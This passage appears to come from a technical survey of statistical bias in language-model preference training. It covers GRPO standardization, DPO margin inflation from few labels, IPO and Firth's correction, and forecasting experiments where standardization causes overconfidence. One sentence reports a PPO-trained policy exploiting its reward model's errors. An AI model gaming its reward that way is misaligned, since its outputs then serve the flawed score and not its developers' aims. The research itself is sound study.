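With more than two answers, pooled preferences can form a cycle even if every individual is consistent, as *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) explains. Groups of two then have no majority winner to converge on. Munos and colleagues describe such a cycle in a population of three types of people in nearly equal numbers. Their ideal policy gives each answer about a third of the probability, whereas maximizing a reward model's score would always give the same answer.

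Vojnovic and Yun also ignore clipping, arguing that it does not matter if steps are small enough. Gao and colleagues add that clipping has no effect at a stationary policy, because the probabilities no longer change. In their simulations, clipped training with up to eight passes over each batch ended close to the predicted policies. But the rewards in those simulations depended on the other answers in the group, and the predictions they checked did not involve two competing end points. When there are two, as in the groups of eight above, clipping could affect which one a run reaches.

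The formulas assume that each prompt's distribution can change independently. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so the prompts' relative weights also matter. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that the approach still works in a real model. In their four-option test, they trained the model on 128 prompts, with a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Standardized GRPO with groups of four and eight came within 0.01 of the calculated probability for each option. But all the prompts used the same four quality levels, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when prompts require conflicting changes to the shared parameters.

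Training also has to run long enough. In the example with A and B, when the policy is evenly split, it takes about 50 groups of two for the average push toward A to add up to as much as the random error. With groups of eight, there is almost no average push at an even split, so a short run would mostly reflect chance.

Training may omit the penalty altogether. Vojnovic and Yun used 0.04 as a realistic penalty strength because it was the default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The *TRL documentation* now describes leaving the penalty out as common practice. Without it, the closed forms eventually give the winning answer all of the probability, so any intermediate preference in the finished model reflects when training stopped.

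## Small-sample bias in learning from fixed preference pairs

In DPO, which trains on fixed answer pairs, the small sample is the people who judged each pair, rather than the answers in a group. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect a typical dataset to have one label per pair, or a few at most.

### How DPO turns labels into probabilities

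The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The margin $m = r_A - r_B$ is the log-odds of preferring A. A margin of 0 means an even split, 0.85 means 70% prefer A, and 2.2 means 90% do.

Developers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to fit the policy directly. They start from the exponential formula for standard training from human feedback, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, leaving

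$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

DPO puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula and maximizes the likelihood of the labels. A label favouring A pushes the margin up with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.1 at 2.2 and 0.01 at 4.6, but never reaches zero.

Suppose $k$ of $n$ people prefer A and no other data affects this pair. The gradients from the two groups cancel when the margin $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m) = k/n$, so the estimated margin is $\log(k/(n-k))$. If everyone prefers A, increasing the margin always lowers the loss, so the estimate is infinite.

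### Why the estimated margin is too large

The share $k/n$ is an unbiased estimate of the true preference $p$, but the log-odds curve gets steeper toward 0 and 1. Above one half, overestimating the share therefore raises the log-odds by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. A second-order Taylor expansion gives a bias of about

$$\frac{2p-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}$$

The bias is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so it pushes estimates away from zero. At a true preference of 70%, the bias is about 0.05 with 20 labels and 0.01 with 100. The average estimate is strictly undefined for any number of labels, because the labels could always be unanimous.

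Infinite estimates also occur in models with many parameters. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recount Ford's 1957 condition for avoiding them in that model. For every division of the competitors into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Kosmidis and Firth (2018) give an example from basketball in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated strength was minus infinity. Standard software reported −19.24 with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Similarly, an answer that appears in only one preference pair, with one label, has won or lost its only comparison, so its estimated strength is also infinite.

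### Four labels and a true preference of 70%

The table shows every possible result when four people judge a pair and 70% of the population prefers A. The last column adds half a label to each side before taking the log-odds. The true margin is 0.85.

| Labels for A | Probability | Plain log-odds | Log-odds with one half added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 24.0% | infinite | 2.20 |
| 3 of 4 | 41.2% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
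| 2 of 4 | 26.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 7.6% | −1.10 | −0.85 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.8% | minus infinity | −2.20 |

About a quarter of the sets are unanimous. Discarding them would reverse the bias, because the plain estimates from the remaining sets average only 0.49. The corrected estimates average 0.79, about 6% too low, but they still vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.96.

With one label per pair, every set of labels is unanimous, so the corrected estimate is always 1.10 or −1.10. It averages 0.44, about half the true margin. No other finite score is unbiased for every $p$ either. The average of any such score is a polynomial in $p$, like the average update from a group of fixed size, so it stays finite as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, where the log-odds go to infinity.

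### Firth's penalized likelihood

Adding half a label to each side is the simplest case of a general method that David Firth published in 1993. It maximizes the log-likelihood plus a penalty:

$$\ell(\theta) + \tfrac12 \log \det I(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $I(\theta)$ for the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine them. For a single pair, the information about the margin is $n\,p(1-p)$, so the penalty is, apart from a constant, $\tfrac12\log p + \tfrac12\log(1-p)$. This is the log-likelihood of half a label added to each side. The penalty removes the bias term of order $1/n$ and keeps the estimate finite, because it falls to minus infinity as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) contrasts this "preventive" approach with the jackknife, which can only correct estimates that are already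 finite.

Kosmidis and Firth prove that the penalized estimates in logistic regression are always finite and that they shrink the fitted probabilities toward one half. Their proof requires the data to be rich enough to determine every parameter. A language model with billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons fails this condition, so the determinant used in the penalty is zero and the penalty is undefined.

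Developers could still apply the correction to each pair separately. A single label for A would then count as a 75% preference for A, and four unanimous labels as a 90% preference. This amounts to label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 for one label and 0.1 for four. No published work appears to have tested Firth's penalty in DPO.

### From an inflated margin to an overconfident policy

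Rearranging the formula for the margin shows its effect on the learned preference:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{m/\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of any finite margin, but not of an infinite one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2023) made this argument against DPO. If 80% of people prefer A to B but everyone in a small sample prefers A, the optimal policy under DPO never gives B, however large $\beta$ is. In a sample of four labels, all four favour A 41% of the time.

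The next table shows the probability of A after DPO has fully fitted the labels. It uses the earlier 70% preference and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, and it treats each pair as isolated.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | True preference known | Four of four labels, plain | Four of four, one half added | Average over all label sets, plain | Average, one half added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
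| 0.1 | 99.98% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| 10 | 52% | 100% | 55% | 63% | 52% |

The objection applies most clearly in the last row. A penalty of 10 should keep the model close to an even split, but it does not constrain unanimous pairs, which raise the average to 63%. The half-label correction nearly removes this error.

At $\beta = 1$, the plain method gets the average probability of A exactly right, because each policy gives A its observed share of the labels. The method is therefore unbiased for the probability, although it is biased for the margin and overconfident on individual prompts. The correction makes the average probability less accurate.

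At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, even perfect knowledge of the 70% preference for A leads to a policy that almost always gives A. If the goal is to reflect the population, this near-certainty is a distortion that remains even with unlimited labels. More labels would make it worse on average, because some prompts currently end up tied or favouring B by chance.

In an experiment with three possible answers, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues labelled each pair once, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. DPO gave the top answer all the probability at every penalty strength they tried. They suggest that training with a separate reward model is less prone to this because, in practice, the reward model underfits the labels and gives finite rewards, which the penalty can restrain.

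Fisch and colleagues proved a more general result for datasets in which no answer appears in more than one pair and every answer has its own parameter. The best fit then has infinite margins for any $\beta$, and $\beta$ affects only how fast the margins grow during training. Because the loss depends on relative probabilities, a policy can approach the minimum loss while making even the preferred answers very unlikely and moving nearly all its probability to texts outside the dataset.

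### A bounded target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the log-ratio gap, $m/\beta$, toward $1/(2\beta)$ for each label. If $k$ of $n$ labels favour A, the best fit for an isolated pair is

$$\frac{m}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{k}{n} - \frac12\right)$$

IPO's estimate is a linear function of the observed share, so it is unbiased for its own target even with a single label. At $\beta = 1$, four unanimous labels for A lead to a 62% probability of A instead of 100%. But IPO avoids the bias by changing the target, so it would give A only 55% even if the true preference of 70% were known exactly.

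A model can get worse at unrelated tasks even when the margin on its training pairs is bounded. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models with DPO and IPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With both methods, the models then did significantly worse on tests of mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

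Later methods also give the margin a finite stopping point. The penalty in *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) leaves DPO's push unchanged while the model ranks the pair incorrectly, then subtracts a constant $\varepsilon$ from the push once the ranking is correct. When the data clearly support one answer and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the margin therefore settles where the predicted preference is $1-\varepsilon$. Label smoothing has the same stopping point.

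*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the error caused by limited data from the errors caused by limits on what the model can express and by preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Its finite-sample guarantees apply to models whose scores have a cap. The error from preferences that do not fit Bradley–Terry remains even with unlimited labels. Bradley–Terry requires the margin of A over C to equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C, and real preferences may not satisfy this even when they form a consistent ranking.

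### Repeated and soft labels

When several people judge a pair, developers can train on a soft label, which is the share of votes for each answer. Many instead keep only the majority choice, which makes every pair look unanimous. If 70% of the population prefers answer A, a majority of five judges will favour A 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 judges will favour it 98% of the time. Adding judges therefore moves the training data further from the population's 70/30 split.

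Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found substantial disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. They trained one eight-billion-parameter reward model on the majority labels and another on every individual label. On new pairs where people largely agreed, the majority-label model predicted an average preference of 79% for the answer it ranked higher, compared with 67% for the model trained on every label. Keeping every label made the predictions less extreme, but each model's predictions were about as strong on pairs that divided people as on pairs where people agreed.

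Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also found that soft labels led to smaller margins than majority labels. After training on MultiPref, the soft-label model's predicted probabilities had a larger squared error than the majority-label model's on one benchmark (0.209 against 0.194) but a smaller one on another (0.236 against 0.295). They also used the reward models to train a one-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy trained with the majority-label model quickly deteriorated as it exploited that model's errors. This suggests that inflated margins can affect the policy, although a larger reward model, rather than people, judged the results.

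Label smoothing makes every pair equally uncertain, so it does not provide the same information as real votes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared the two in classification, using a test set with 100 human labels per item. The models' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.64 after training on soft labels from real votes, and at 0.45 to 0.49 with five versions of smoothing. In DPO, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses averaged votes to set how cautious training is on each pair. With only one label per pair, its method reduces to plain DPO unless developers add smoothing.

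### How much pooling across prompts helps

Calculations for isolated pairs leave out what a language model learns from similar prompts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one label and each contrasting a brief answer with a detailed one, and that for each pair 70% of people prefer the brief answer. If the model has to use the same margin for all the pairs, it effectively has 1,000 labels for that margin, so the bias is about 0.001 and the standard error 0.07. If it can memorize each pair separately, the fitted margin is infinite for every pair.

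*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that drawing a new label from the votes at each pass over the data optimizes the same average objective as training on the soft label. Single labels on many interchangeable pairs can have the same effect, provided the model treats the pairs alike.

Firth's method can be used to measure small-sample bias. In a large Bradley–Terry model, its correction adds $h/2$ of a label to each side of a pair, where $h$ is the pair's leverage, or how much its fitted probability depends on its own labels. An isolated pair has a leverage of 1, and the leverages sum to the number of free parameters. If 100 parameters described 10,000 pairs, the average leverage would be 0.01 and the correction would be negligible.

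Some evidence suggests substantial pooling. The 79% average confidence that Zhang and colleagues measured is far from certainty, even though the model had seen only one majority label per pair. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations with 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label a much larger set. DPO on the original labels needed 1,000 to 2,500 of them to match the results, so the 500 labels carried information about many other pairs. But the comparison measured how often the trained model's answers won, which is weak evidence of whether its margins were the right size.

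The number of labels can also overstate the effective sample. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that when there are many parameters relative to observations, even finite estimates can be far too large, giving predictions close to 0 or 1 for uncertain outcomes. When nearly everyone shares a preference, the number of dissenting labels matters more than the total. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) simulated 500 or 1,000 observations in which only 0.5% or 1% had the rarer outcome. With 20 or 50 variables, ordinary logistic regression often behaved as if the data were perfectly separable.

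Pooling can introduce its own errors when a model cannot fit every pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tested a simple policy with three answers. When each pair of answers had 10 comparisons, DPO improved the average reward. When one pair had 50 comparisons and the other two had 5 each, DPO reversed part of the correct ranking and reduced the average reward. More labels in the same proportions would not fix the reversal.

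Researchers could measure pooling directly by retraining a model with one pair's label reversed and checking how much its predicted preference for that pair changes. In logistic regression, this change is approximately the leverage. A change near 1 would mean that the model had memorized the pair, while a change near 0 would mean that it relied on the other pairs. Repeating the test after each pass over the data would show when memorization begins. Researchers could also compare training on 10,000 pairs judged once with training on 2,500 pairs judged four times, which keeps the number of labels fixed.

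Such tests also need several labels for each held-out pair, to check the predicted preferences against the population's. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, warn that the obvious measure, the squared gap between the prediction and the observed share of votes, is biased. It overstates the true squared error by $p(1-p)/n$ on average. With four labels and a 70% preference, a perfect prediction would appear to be off by about 23 percentage points. Subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share, removes this bias exactly but requires at least two labels per pair.

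## Experiments on probability forecasts

Checking a model's predicted preferences against a population requires several votes on every pair. Probability forecasts allow a cleaner check because researchers can set the true probability in a simulation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and checked the accuracy of those probabilities. The competing answers are the probabilities a model could state, so its learned preference is how often it states each one.

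### Two forecasting tasks

Let $p$ be the event's true probability and $x$ the model's forecast. The reward is $\log x$ if the event happens and $\log(1-x)$ if it does not. The expected reward, $p\log x + (1-p)\log(1-x)$, is highest at $x = p$, so a model that maximizes it forecasts the true probability. Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 questions and assigned each at random to one of 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of a "yes", drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each question got a single random outcome. The model was a table of parameters, one for each pairing of a category with one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%. It could represent any distribution over forecasts, so a lack of capacity can't explain its errors.

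They also trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on real data from a CRISPR screen. In such a screen, biologists reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measure how the cell's other genes respond. Given a gene and 15 markers of a pattern of cell activity, the model had to state the chance that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. They sampled four forecasts per prompt during training and tested the model on suppressed genes that were not in the training data.

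The calibration error in the table comes from sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast in a bin and the share of its events that happened. Accuracy measures only whether the forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

| Training method | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (standardized) | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
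| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, standardized GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below it. These extreme forecasts account for the whole error. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the events happen 75% of the time, 24 points below the 99% forecast. Accuracy stays the same because 70% and 99% are on the same side of 50%. However, the model can no longer rank events on the same side of 50%, since it gives 99% to both a 55% event and a 95% event. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking, was 0.75 with standardization and 0.82 with the other methods.

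Clipping made almost no difference when Bereket and Leskovec repeated the simulation with ten updates per batch and two clipping thresholds, one of them very tight. Standardized GRPO had the same error of 0.239 each time, and no other method had an error above 0.008.

In the gene experiment, Bereket and Leskovec picked the point in training with the best validation reward for the three well-calibrated methods. They evaluated standardized GRPO at that same point, although its validation reward had started falling much earlier, to see how it would develop with further training. The 0.292 is therefore a result of prolonged training, and stopping early would probably have given a less overconfident model.

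### Why the extreme forecast wins

A single outcome determines all the rewards in a group, as when one rater scores every answer. Suppose the true probability is 70% and a group of two contains forecasts of 70% and 99%. The 99% forecast gets a reward 0.35 higher than the other if the event happens and 3.40 lower if it doesn't. Its reward is 0.78 lower on average, so mean-centring makes the 99% forecast less likely.

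Standardization reduces both gaps to +1 and −1, so for any two different forecasts, the higher one has an average advantage of

$$p\cdot(+1) + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p-1$$

At a true probability of 70% this is 0.4, whatever the two forecasts are, so training favours 99% over 70% as strongly as it favours 70% over 10%. The choice of scoring rule makes no difference either, because any rule that rewards higher forecasts when the event happens and lower ones when it doesn't would give the same scores. When $p$ is below one half, training favours the lower forecast.

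Larger groups retain some information about the size of the gaps, but not when the model is choosing between only two forecasts. In that case, as with two answers and a shared rater, only how often each forecast wins matters, and the average update toward the higher forecast is a positive multiple of $2p-1$ at every group size. If a model almost always forecasts the correct 70% and occasionally 80%, nearly every group that produces an update contains only those two forecasts, and 80% becomes more likely. Once the model has settled on 80%, the same happens with 90%, so only the highest available forecast is stable. A penalty for drifting from the reference model could stop this, but its weight of 0.001 in the gene experiment is tiny compared with an average advantage of 0.4.

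Group size matters more while the forecasts are still spread out. The next table gives the average advantage of two forecasts when the true probability is 70% and the model is equally likely to state any of the 99 values.

| Scoring rule and group size | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized, $G=2$ | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Standardized, very large $G$ | +0.40 | −0.45 |
| Mean-centred, $G=2$ | +0.18 | −0.21 |

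Training with groups of two favours the 99% forecast from the start. Training with very large groups initially favours the true probability, because when the forecasts are spread evenly, the rewards vary by the same amount under either outcome, and dividing by their standard deviation changes only their scale. Bereket and Leskovec found the same result in a calculation with groups of 1,000. They also found that it no longer holds once the forecasts concentrate around 70%, and that the pull toward extreme forecasts grows as the model becomes more overconfident. Finite-group bias therefore changes the path of training, but the large-group distortion is enough to make the final model overconfident.

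### The target with several outcomes

Many events have more than two possible outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what standardization does to forecasts that give a probability to each. Let $q(k)$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, given the evidence the model has. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's possible forecasts if outcome $k$ happens, and $\epsilon$ the small constant in GRPO's denominator. In very large groups, the average standardized update is a multiple of the one that a proper scoring rule would give if the true probabilities were

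$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

The target therefore gives less weight to an outcome if the model's forecasts would earn widely varying rewards when it happens. The target equals the true probabilities only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. It also changes whenever the model changes, so the formula gives the direction of the next update but not where training will end.

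For a yes-or-no event, the formula simplifies when the forecasts cluster closely around some value $m$. The spread of rewards under each outcome is then proportional to the slope of the scoring rule at $m$. Let $S_1$ be the reward for a forecast when the event happens and $S_0$ the reward when it does not. A smooth proper rule has its highest average reward at the true probability, whatever that is, so its slopes must satisfy $m\,S_1'(m) + (1-m)\,S_0'(m) = 0$. The ratio of the spreads $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is therefore $m/(1-m)$, and if $\epsilon$ is negligible,

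$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$$

The odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model already gives. With a true probability of 70%:

| Forecasts cluster around | Target of the next update |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 95% |

The target is always above the current forecasts, so the model keeps raising them even after they exceed the true probability. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that every strictly proper scoring rule would cause the same overconfidence, but did not prove it. For closely clustered forecasts, this follows from the slope condition for every smooth rule.

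In the first row, though, the target is closer to an even split than the true probabilities are, so standardization does not always make forecasts too extreme. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is sharper than the truth if more likely outcomes have smaller values of $\sigma_k$. Without that ordering, the target can be flatter or, with three or more outcomes, can shift probability between them. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their $\sigma_k$ are in the ratio 1:2:4, the target is 71%, 21% and 7%. If the ratio is 4:2:1, the target is 26%, 32% and 42%, which gives the least likely outcome the highest probability.

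### Forecasts of real events

Ye and colleagues tested the effect on GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. For each forecast, the model searched an archive of news articles published before the forecast date, then gave a probability for every possible outcome. Each group contained 16 attempts. In the test, each trained model made 3,188 forecasts, covering 230 later events at several dates each.

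They trained one pair of models on the log score and another on the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. In each pair, they trained one model with the division by the standard deviation and the other without it. The table gives the Brier scores on the test. Lower is better, and an invalid forecast gets 2, the worst possible score.

| Reward in training | Brier score, standardized | Brier score, mean-centred | Invalid forecasts, standardized | Invalid forecasts, mean-centred |
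|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The model scored 0.731 before training, and a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Training with standardization thus made the model worse, and about as bad as that uniform forecast.

In the pair trained on the Brier score, invalid forecasts account for about half of the gap, and excluding them gives averages of about 0.71 and 0.67. In the pair trained on the log score, excluding them changes almost nothing. Ye and colleagues also compared each pair on the forecasts that were valid for both models. The models trained without the division still scored significantly better, but the two models in each pair did not differ significantly in how often the outcome they rated most likely was correct. Most of the loss came from stated probabilities that did not match the observed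 frequencies. The standardized models were too confident, although the theory also allows other distortions.

The theory does not fit this experiment exactly, because it assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, and here each attempt did its own search. The statistical tests account for variation between test questions but not between training runs, so they don't show how much the results would differ in another run with the same settings.

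An earlier experiment points the same way. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, using the Brier score and groups of four. With standardization, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme. An extreme forecast is not necessarily wrong, but a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% never has the best expected Brier score when the event is uncertain. Turtel and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the loss of the rare, large penalties for confident mistakes, which matches the calculation for groups of two. However, some answers from the model trained without standardization mixed languages or contained gibberish.

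### What these experiments say about group size

The comparisons isolate the effect of the division well. The group size was the same within each pair, so a small group alone cannot explain why only one model was overconfident. But the comparisons do not show that a small group is necessary for overconfidence, because none of them varied the group size. The overconfidence appeared with groups of 4 and 16, and the calculation above predicts it for groups of any size.

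Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used standardization with 16 samples per question in some experiments and 32 in others, and reports no apparent difference in results. This is weak evidence that the number of samples doesn't matter, because the experiments with 32 samples also gave the model more background information. In addition, the main experiments scored forecasts by how closely they matched the market's current probability, rather than by what happened. The same forecast therefore earns the highest reward every time, and the mechanism described above does not operate because no random outcome can reverse the ranking.

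Levy trained some models on outcomes, and they settled on forecasting 50% for every question instead of going to extremes. Levy attributes this to noisy feedback. The models may also have been unable to tell which events were likely. In that case, $2p-1$ would be close to zero on average, and standardization would hardly push the forecasts either way.

In a separate test, Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One model learned from the correct number, and another from a random outcome of 0 or 100 drawn with that probability. The second model gave the correct number about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the first and about 67.5% for a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. Levy concluded that random outcomes were actively harmful. But the division used in standardization would also push answers away from the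 correct number toward 0 or 100, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the noise. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says this weakens the results based on outcomes.

Two other studies varied the group size when training models to state their confidence in their own answers. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.17 for groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Calibration was worst with the largest groups, but it should have been best there if small groups were the main cause of poor calibration. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found slightly better calibration with groups of 64 than with groups of 32, but it fixed the total number of answers per batch, so doubling the group size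 also halved the number of different questions. In both studies, one answer in a group can be right while another is wrong, so the forecasts do not share an outcome as they do in event forecasting.

Small groups can work well for forecasting when training leaves out the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports one such case. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with the Brier score and groups of eight. The model's score on unseen questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mantic notes that different forecasts almost always earn different rewards. Unanimous groups, which cause much of the finite-group bias when rewards are 0 or 1, are therefore rare.

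Researchers could run the missing test with little compute in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, training models with and without the division at group sizes from two to 64 while keeping the total number of samples and the average update size the same. They would need more than two group sizes because Gao and colleagues found, in a different task, that the distortion from standardization does not rise or fall steadily with group size. If the calculations above are right, the standardized models should become overconfident at every size, though those with large groups may first approach the true probabilities. The mean-centred models should stay close to the true probabilities throughout training.

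## Experiments with human opinions, differing users and mixed goals

In the forecasting experiments, dividing by the standard deviation caused overconfidence, but subtracting the group mean did no harm. Subtracting the mean is harmless only if each answer's reward does not depend on the other answers in its group. Such rewards favour giving the highest-scoring answer every time, so a developer who wants a spread of opinions needs a reward that does depend on the other answers, such as one with a bonus for differing from them. Gao and colleagues show that, with this kind of reward, subtracting the group mean changes the training objective.

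### Why the group mean cancels part of a diversity bonus

Suppose each answer's reward is its quality plus a bonus proportional to its average distance from the other $G-1$ answers. Let $D(y)$ be the average distance between answer $y$ and a random answer from the policy. When the model samples $y$, the bonus for $y$ is $D(y)$ on average. Sampling $y$ also affects the bonuses of the other $G-1$ answers. Each of these bonuses averages $G-1$ distances, one of which is the distance to $y$, so $y$ contributes an average of $D(y)/(G-1)$ to each bonus and $D(y)$ to their total.

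The gradient of the group's average reward counts both effects, so it gives $y$ credit for $2D(y)$. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers, which now contains $D(y)/(G-1)$. The credit that remains is

$$D(y) - \frac{D(y)}{G-1} = \frac{G-2}{G-1}\,D(y), \qquad\text{a share of}\qquad \frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

of the correct amount. The share is 0 in groups of two, 1/3 in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. Mean-centring, which only rescales RLOO, gives the same shares. The quality part keeps its full weight relative to the bonus, so training favours quality over diversity more than the designer asked for. In groups of two, the two answers are equally far from each other and earn the same bonus, which the subtraction removes. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot bring it back.

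The shortfall below one half, $1/(2(G-1))$, is finite-group bias. The missing half is a large-group distortion, because even in a very large group an answer gets credit only for its own bonus and not for what it adds to the others. This half counts as missing only if the target is the group's total reward. If a designer wants to credit each answer with its own bonus alone, the large-group limit is correct and the whole error comes from small groups. Gao and colleagues use the group's total as the target because researchers judge most of these methods by properties of whole sets of answers. The subtraction also gives an answer credit for lowering the rewards of the others, which is wrong under either target.

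Tripling the bonus in groups of four, or multiplying it by 7/3 in groups of eight, restores the correct average update, but no multiplier works in groups of two. This correction also requires the distance between two answers to affect both their rewards equally. When the reward multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, no multiplier restores the correct update exactly.

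Larger groups can even reduce the share of the available reward that training achieves. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would end for a reward that multiplies correctness by the number of distinct strategies in the group. GRPO would reach 67% of the available group reward with groups of two, but 44% with groups of eight.

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits an answer with what it adds to the group. Let $R(S)$ be the total reward of a set of answers $S$, calculated as if that set were the whole group $\mathcal{G}$:

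$$A_i^{\text{Team}} = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G} \text{ without } y_i)$$

The second term does not depend on answer $i$, so it is a valid baseline. For rewards built from pairwise distances, the method needs no extra calls to a model. In groups of two, leaving one answer out leaves no pair to compare, so Gao and colleagues estimate the second term from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch. In their example, the variance at group sizes of four or more was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO.

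### Predicted end points in a real model

The same analysis predicts stationary policies, and Gao and colleagues tested these predictions on the model that answers four-option questions with a single letter. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each answer earned a bonus equal to the share of other answers in its group that chose a different option. The table gives the probability of the best option after 500 training steps without a drift penalty. The row without a group baseline shows the large-group limit of mean-centring, because the average updates of the two methods have the same direction.

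| Method | Group size | Predicted | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred GRPO | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Mean-centred GRPO | 4 | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Mean-centred GRPO | 8 | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| No group baseline | 2, 4 and 8 | 75.0% | 75.0–75.8% |
| Team-GRPO | 2, 4 and 8 | 53.7% | 53.2–54.1% |

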